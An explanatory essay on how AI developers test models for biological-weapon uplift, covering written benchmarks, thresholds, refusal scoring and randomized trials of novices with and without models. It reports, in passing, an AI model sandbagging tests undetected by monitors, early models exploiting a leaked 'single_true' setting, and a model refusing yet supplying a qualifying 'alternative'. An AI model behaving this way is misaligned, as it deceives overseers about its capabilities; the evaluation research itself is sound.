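Developers can't let someone try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they mostly use written and computer-based tests of harmless skills that the work would also require. The newest models outscore expert virologists on some of these tests, so developers can no longer rule out that a model would help an attacker. But a high score doesn't show that an attacker using the model could do the laboratory work.

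### From a harm scenario to a test

Test designers start with a harm scenario, such as an untrained person trying to produce a known disease agent, and ask which missing skill would most likely stop that person. One candidate is troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. A novice may have a good protocol and still not know what to change when the result is wrong.

A capability threshold states how much help would be too much. For OpenAI, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company's "Critical" level concerns more advanced abilities, such as designing new threats. Testers can't ask a model to do either, so they choose stand-in tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills. They also need a point of comparison and a rule for what happens when a model scores above it. The table shows these choices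 for one test at each level, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that limits the attacker | Hands-on knowledge of laboratory work | Predicting what a biological change will do |
| Stand-in task | Find the mistake in an ordinary experiment | Predict how mutations affect a well-studied human protein |
| Where the line comes from | Scores of 12 PhD scientists | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
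| Line | 36.4% | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 0.40 |

Every step depends on the one before it. If the designers are wrong about which skill limits an attacker, even a perfect test of that skill is a poor measure of the danger. For example, troubleshooting questions would miss a model that mainly helped someone obtain materials.

### Ruling a capability out

A written test is better at ruling out a capability than at showing that a model has it. A model that can't find an obvious mistake in a routine protocol probably can't guide a novice through a harder one, but a model that finds it may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Establishing that a model can help requires a more realistic test, such as having novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without it.

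Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being able to give dangerous help. If it can, it passes the test 95% of the time, and if it can't, it still passes 60% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

After a pass, it is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

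The pass barely changes the estimate. The failure lowers it substantially, but only if the test brought out the model's best performance. If dangerous models deliberately failed a quarter of the tests they could pass, a failure would lower the estimate only to 15%.

A test also becomes less useful as models improve. Once nearly every new model passes, testers learn almost nothing from another pass and need a harder test that some models still fail.

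### Questions about failed experiments

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, and its ProtocolQA section covers troubleshooting. OpenAI adapted 108 of the ProtocolQA questions. Each question presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. In a bread-making version, the recipe would say to mix the yeast into boiling water, the question would report that the loaf didn't rise, and the right answer would be to use cooler water.

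OpenAI removed the answer options, so a model had to find the error instead of picking the most plausible suggestion. It then gave the questions to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use tools, did best among the models tested in July 2025 but scored below both human scores.

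Because the protocols in ProtocolQA are public, a model could spot a changed step by remembering the original, without understanding why the step matters. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench makes this harder by having PhD scientists write out protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps substantially. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. Review by other experts left 156 questions on 52 protocols.

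Twelve more PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its baseline. That is lower than the median expert's score on ProtocolQA, so the unpublished protocols were apparently hard for people too. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one different expert could have changed it noticeably.

GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% in September 2026, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused. If the adjustment leaves those questions out, Astra refused about 24% of the test. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to its limit and is considering retiring it.

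### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most widely used of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions, some of which include images, cover practical work in virology laboratories and focus on methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

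Each question lists several statements, any number of which may be correct. Scoring is by exact match, so one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, and both experts' and models' scores look low. If a question has five statements and each judgement is independent, an expert's score of 22% corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and a model's score of 58% corresponds to about 90%.

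| Who took the test | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, without AI | baseline | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | September 2026 | 57.8% |

In 2025 the leading model already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Experts often answer only a subset of the questions, so some of these comparisons are based on few answers. On another SecureBio test, the one expert whom GPT-5.5 did not beat on every measure had answered only two questions in their field.

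The question format can change how people compare with models. In July 2025 OpenAI reported results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which it describes as multiple-choice. The average human score was 40%, and all the models exceeded it, even GPT-4o from 2024. Experts scored only 22% on the VCT, probably in part because its scoring is stricter. Since even GPT-4o beat the human average, the multiple-choice version had stopped being able to rule out human-level troubleshooting ability long before models reached 50% on the VCT.

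SecureBio has built other tests in the same style. One covers general molecular biology methods, and another, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers work with human pathogens of particular concern. World-Class Biology has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A model that does better on one of these tests doesn't always do better on the others. Astra set a new record on the VCT, but it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens (65.9% and 66.5%) and worse on World-Class Biology (61.6% and 67.6%).

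### Getting a model's best performance

Public models refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so testing them may measure their safeguards more than their knowledge. Developers therefore give testers access with some safeguards removed. If only the filter software that blocks risky requests is turned off, the model still refuses requests it learned to refuse in training. A helpful-only version, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree", has neither the filters nor the trained refusals.

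Removing a model's refusals can raise its score a lot, but it doesn't always. On one computer-based task about screening DNA orders, the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record, while the version meant for release refused the task completely. On the human protein task in the first table, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and its ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores.

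Refusals also complicate the scoring. Testers can count a refusal as a wrong answer, which understates what the model knows, or leave the question out:

corrected score = correct answers / questions answered

The corrected score is reliable only if the model answers most of the test. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogens test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been the easiest, so SecureBio marks such results as doubtful.

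A model can refuse and still give an answer. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run but still earned points because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the criteria. Counting refusals would have made it seem that the safeguards worked every time.

The software around a model can also make its abilities look weaker than they are. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below those of the older o3. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound for reasons like this, because better prompts, tools or training might improve the model's performance.

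Web access can inflate scores by letting a model find the answers online. OpenAI first reported 43% for o3 on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert, and lowered the figure after removing more of this contamination. Models can also find clues in an unpublished test. In a protein test with five candidates per question, OpenAI didn't tell the models that only one candidate was right, but some early versions of Astra inferred this from a software setting whose name contained "single_true".

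The released Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0% on that test. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. If credit required naming the one right candidate, random guessing would have scored about 20%, so the zeros probably reflect the format more than a lack of biological knowledge. OpenAI has retired the test.

A model could also score low on purpose. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra held back in the biology tests, where nobody told it to. But it weakens any argument that relies on a low score, because monitoring the model's written reasoning may not reveal deliberate underperformance.

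### Novices with and without models

All the scores so far are for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) tested what novices could do with a model's help. It used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, all done on paper or on a computer. One group could use several models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The control group had only the internet and had to avoid AI search summaries.

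Fifty-seven people took part. Ten of them, most of whom had backgrounds in subjects like English, film and psychology, took the written tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and Python experience, did the long coding tasks, usually one task each in one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

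After adjusting for differences between people and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the accuracy with models and p₀ the accuracy without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two rounded accuracies, which is what most readers would understand by "times more accurate", is about 17 / 5 = 3.4. That is still a large effect.

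| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. The exception was general molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, and more time might have helped the experts a good deal. Extra time alone wasn't enough for novices to do well, because the control group had just as long and scored 5.1% on the VCT, not far above guessing.

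The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where the novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result is weak evidence that the novices added something, because a few participants found questions from the test posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

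Models made no clear difference on the long virology task, but only 15 people did it, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. All of them received the published paper behind the task and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the benefit, because the novices no longer had to find the right source. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding information rather than understanding it.

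Participants with models were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control group. Unlike in a written test, a wrong answer in a laboratory could waste weeks of work.

In the study's most quoted claim, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. A language model produced these figures by coding what participants had written, and participants who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one. The percentages also fit a total of 77 cases, which is more than the number of people in the study, so some people were probably counted more than once. The same coding recorded model refusals for 22% of the control group, who weren't supposed to be using a model.

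### From scores to a decision

The first strong safeguards were introduced because tests could no longer rule out the capability, although they hadn't proved danger. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help those safeguards are meant to address.

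OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later, although its results were mixed:

| Test, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | All models above the average human score of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | All models below the median expert's 42% |
| Hands-on and little-known knowledge, unpublished questions | All models above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but below the expert consensus of 80% |

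OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The model would not have counted as "High" under a rule requiring it to beat the median expert on every test. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each was only slightly better than the last, but several small improvements could cross the threshold without any of them looking important.

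By July 2026 the "High" label had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. The harder question now is whether models have reached the next level.

Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and used the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Any error in the judgement about Mythos 5 would therefore carry over to Opus 5. Anthropic had called that earlier judgement "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

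Anthropic has also begun to release the same model in two forms. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk biology tasks.

OpenAI now uses four stand-in tasks for the "Critical" level. All of them ask the model to predict laboratory results that the public can't look up:

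| What the model predicts | Line | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-delivery virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well viral proteins enter cells, from existing measurements | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

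Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of these tasks. That is reassuring only if the thresholds are set correctly, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. They aren't based on human performance, as the one for TroubleshootingBench is. On the gene-delivery task, Astra's 0.528 is well above the 0.288 scored by a simple existing program, but this comparison doesn't show how close Astra is to being dangerous.

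Companies can also move a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to a change in how Anthropic describes the danger from new weapons. The description originally covered significant help to attackers in general, but the later version covers only models that could replace scarce, world-leading human experts. He argues that this threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that only a lack of expertise holds attackers back. Better scores or baselines couldn't resolve his objection, because it concerns which skill the threshold treats as the limiting one.

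Thresholds may matter less in future, at least at Anthropic. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can take account of mixed results like those in July 2025, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company followed its own rule.

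### Whether written tests overstate the danger

The main objection to these tests is that answering questions is much easier than doing the work. Whoever writes a question about a failed experiment has already described the failure and decided which details matter. A novice would have to notice the problem and describe it to the model. When the reporter who built a drone with chatbots had a misplaced wire, the chatbot couldn't diagnose the problem because he didn't know to mention the wire.

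Experts who tried the models raised similar doubts. OpenAI had seven specialists each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected inexperienced users to still need practical skills and judgement, partly because some of the model's wrong details could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. A year later, SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped even experts, but that its limited judgement made human input necessary. Zhang and colleagues also say it is an open question whether their results carry over to laboratory work.

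The argument for using written tests anyway is that developers have to decide whether a model needs special protection before anyone knows if practical skill would still stop most novices. Failing a test of necessary knowledge gives a developer a reason to release the model without that protection, and passing removes the reason, even if most novices would still lack the skill. A false alarm means that legitimate researchers have some requests refused, whereas a missed danger could kill many people.

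The strength of this reply depends on whether the safeguards work and how much they hinder ordinary users. In a SecureBio test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless biology questions properly, so the safeguards seem to hinder ordinary users little, at least on that set. But it refused only 66% of the high-risk questions, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

The written tests don't measure practical skill, which is a good reason not to read a VCT score as the probability that a novice would succeed. It is a much weaker reason to remove safeguards, because the tests also don't measure how much protection a novice's lack of practical skill provides. A trial with novices in a real laboratory can measure that directly.

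## A randomized trial of novices in a laboratory

In the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far, 5.2% of novices who could use AI models completed a demanding set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out that AI models doubled novices' chances of success, but it gives some evidence against a much larger effect. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

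### Eight weeks without a protocol

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But they weren't typical of the public, since half studied a biological science and the 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block risky requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group, and network filters blocked AI tools for the internet-only group.

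Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, or measuring very small amounts of liquid
- cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains

The core series of tasks was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate and used a harmless virus, so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous.

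Participants received an objective for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial therefore tested whether people could find and apply instructions, which is a different skill from following a supplied document. Participants given a good protocol might have needed a model less. Zhang and colleagues suspected this had happened in their computer-based study, where novices who received the relevant paper showed no clear benefit from using models.

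The people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Participants used pseudonyms, and two coordinators who didn't assess the samples collected them and mixed the groups. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial ended, but they still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a threshold that favoured either group.

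### Success rates

The table counts everyone who was assigned to a group, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
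| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

The main result comes from only nine successes, five in the internet group and four in the group with models. Moving one success from the first group to the second would have reversed their order. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or having any effect in between.

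The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. Half of the people with models had succeeded by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach half. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

The results call for caution for two reasons. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. They had registered that choice in advance, but the more common two-sided test would have given a P value of roughly 0.1 for all participants. They also did not adjust for testing several tasks. If models made no difference and the results for the last four tasks were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one had a P value below 0.05.

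### How large an effect the trial could detect

The trial was large enough to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates the team expected, but not at the rates it observed. Pilot simulations had suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. For a difference that large, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a significant result.

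The number of people needed depends heavily on how common success is. By the normal approximation, each group needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with models. For a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), z₂ is 0.842. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

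n = 2.487² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

This calculation isn't in the paper, and neither are the others in this table:

| Success rate without models | Success rate with models | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 52 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3.0 | 78 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2.0 | 250 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% | 1.42 | 1,180 |

The first and third rows both show roughly a doubling, but detecting the third takes almost five times as many people because success is much rarer. With 76 and 77 people in its two groups, the trial had only about a 39% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues report a similar figure, 36%, for a doubling of the odds.

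By the same approximation, the trial was roughly large enough to detect a tripling. It is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple novices' chances of completing the core sequence, but very little evidence about smaller effects.

### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks because so few people finished the core sequence. They did this after seeing the results, so it's weaker evidence than a registered test. Their statistical model allows for differences in skill between people and assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore also depends on the results of the other tasks.

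For a typical task of this kind, access to language models multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

For the core sequence, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, although the group with models did slightly worse on it. The estimate is above 1 because that group did better on other tasks. It is reliable only to the extent that help with something like cell culture predicts help with cloning, and the trial gives some reason to doubt that.

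### Counting partial progress

A test that records only success or failure treats someone who gave up on the first day like someone who failed at the last step. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17 steps and doesn't explain the difference.)

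The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. People who reach the fifth step of a task have also passed the first four, so a small early lead can carry through all the later steps. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The result also depends on where the steps are placed. The team had registered one milestone for each task in advance:

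| Milestone | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% |

Ten people in each group reached the milestone for virus production. The group with models was ahead by the lower cutoff for partial success that the 22 steps use for this task.

Partial progress is worth measuring because it shows where people get stuck, and because a trial needs fewer participants to detect differences in common events. It is less useful as a measure of danger. Someone who requests materials sooner counts as making progress even if they never get the procedure to work, which is the ability the trial was designed to test.

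### How the results fit together

The results for single tasks and for the core sequence favor different groups, mainly because of molecular cloning. In the group with models, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only four of them completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, nine succeeded at virus production and five completed all three. Models may have helped people with the other two tasks without helping them finish the cloning, though with numbers this small the difference could also be due to chance.

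Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so more people in the group with models could attempt it. Among participants who succeeded at cell culture, 26% of the group with models and 21% of the internet group went on to produce virus. Some of the apparent benefit of models for virus production may therefore come from their benefit for cell culture.

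The models probably helped people get started and follow routine procedures but did little for the hardest part of the work. In Project Fetch, Claude likewise helped most with the early problem of connecting to the robot. This kind of help can raise the success rate on an easier task and move people further through harder ones, without much changing how many people finish everything.

A longer trial might have produced different results. If models mostly save time, more people with models could have finished the core sequence after twelve weeks. The internet group could also have caught up on cell culture, since its members were still succeeding at it late in the trial.

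### What held people back

The models' errors seem to have mattered most in molecular cloning, which required analysing DNA sequences and choosing specific materials. The models often got both wrong. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Novices often can't recognise a wrong answer that an expert might have noticed before sending the request.

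Some participants may have gotten less help from the models than they could have. Those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the models' output per person ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a novice doesn't know how to describe.

Novices who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at cell culture. I don't think we can conclude from this that more effort with the models wouldn't have helped, because people chose how much to use them. Those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help than those whose cells were thriving, and this could hide a real benefit.

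Tacit knowledge is the third likely obstacle. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos of someone handling cells can show movements that are hard to put into words. But the comparison is slightly biased against the models, because participants could divide their votes among several of them, while YouTube had no close equivalent.

Both groups could use YouTube, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it may explain why the internet group did so well at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it. For this skill, at least, unwritten tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than one might assume, even without AI.

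Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

### Why written tests predicted more

Models from the same period helped novices much more on written tasks, more than tripling their accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI biosecurity risk empirically.

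The two results are compatible because laboratory work also requires people to notice problems for themselves and carry out the solutions by hand. Novices in the trial had weeks to search and try again, which could have helped the internet group make up for some of what it lacked.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, and that their trial may understate what people with more practice could do. Both may be true, but the trial can't distinguish between the two effects because every participant had the same short training. Assigning some participants to much more training with the models would help show how much of the gap between the written tests and the trial comes from people using the models poorly.

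The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| Who made the forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
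|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians implied the smallest relative benefit from models, a success rate about 1.3 times as high. They seem to have overestimated the novices more than the AI. The superforecasters predicted the internet group's success rate closely but expected models to double it, an effect that the trial would probably not have detected even if it was real.

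Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems reasonable, since the trial weakens the case for a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

### What the trial leaves out

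The success rates don't estimate how many novices could build a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Those choices made the work easier than it would be in reality, although the eight-week limit and the ban on studying at home made it harder.

In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, trial co-author Luca Righetti points out that the study covers only one kind of threat, a novice working alone. A model might help a team of experts much more, because they could spot its mistakes and already have the manual skills. Testing that would be harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

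Another limitation is that laboratory trials are slow. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what results on the quicker written tests mean. If a trial gave a worrying result, a company could then tighten the safeguards on a model already in use, but not on one whose weights anyone can download.

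The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It also took four people's full attention for more than a year, and Righetti considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger problem than the cost.

### Other laboratory studies

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had more encouraging results for the model, but they could easily be due to chance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at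 least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time.

After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The number for the other group is unclear because the paper says one more person succeeded but gives the total as three. Specialists also helped people who were stuck, so the figures don't show what either group could have done alone.

The study is more useful for the researchers' observations. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This is like a binding error in reverse, since the instruction was clear but the object didn't exist. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

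Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous part. In the Active Site trial, people who failed at cell culture never tried virus production. Giving them ready-made cells would have provided more data about virus production, but the trial would no longer have measured how many people could complete the whole sequence.

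The UK government's AI Security Institute has also run internal laboratory studies with novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model. The report doesn't give success rates or results for people without a model, so the size of any uplift is unknown. People who used the model more were more likely to succeed, which differs from Active Site's result, but this may be because more persistent people both asked more questions and did better work.

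The institute gives a figure only for writing protocols. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of people could do this with the internet alone, about 34% could with a model. The institute checked some protocols in a laboratory to confirm that its scoring was sound.

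There appear to be no public results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and no public independent reanalysis of the Active Site data. The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones score much higher on written biology tests. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey expected only a small change in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If they are right, a repeat with the same number of participants would be far too small to distinguish that rate from the 6.6% who completed the tasks with the internet alone.

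## Designing a test of whether the document was used

To measure how much a document contributes to a result, testers have to change the document and keep everything else the same. Neither Project Fetch nor the Active Site trial did this.

### Three versions of each item

The model answers each question about a document under three conditions: with no document, with the correct document, and with a copy edited to change the right answer. Suppose a pump's manual says to hold the reset button for three seconds, and the edited copy says seven. The tester records both answers in advance, so each reply can be scored as the original answer, the edited answer or neither.

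Two measures come out of this:

effect of the document = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

following rate = items answered according to the edit / all edited items

The no-document condition measures how well a model can answer from background knowledge and clues in the question. The edited-document condition detects when a model answers from memory despite having the document.

### An invented example with 200 items

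Suppose a model gets 45% of 200 items right without the document and 75% with it:

| | Right with document | Wrong with document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without document | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong without document | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model gained 70 items and lost 10, so the effect is (70 − 10) / 200, or 30 percentage points. Only the items that changed contribute to it, and its standard error is

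√(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n = √(80 − 60² / 200) / 200 ≈ 3.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 22 to 38 points. If the 200 items came from only 20 manuals, the true uncertainty would probably be larger, because one confusing manual can cause ten wrong answers.

The model may have lost the ten items because it misread a page and changed a correct answer, or because its answers vary from run to run. Running the no-document condition twice would show how many answers change by chance alone.

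Now suppose that with the edited documents, the model gives the edited answer on 60% of items (120), the original answer on 25% (50) and some other answer on 15% (30). The 120 edited answers are the best evidence that the model used the documents, because it is unlikely to have memorized them. Some could be lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, so open-ended questions with many possible answers work better.

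The 120 items are also twice the net gain of 60. The model apparently used the document on many items it could have answered without it, and the effect can't measure that use.

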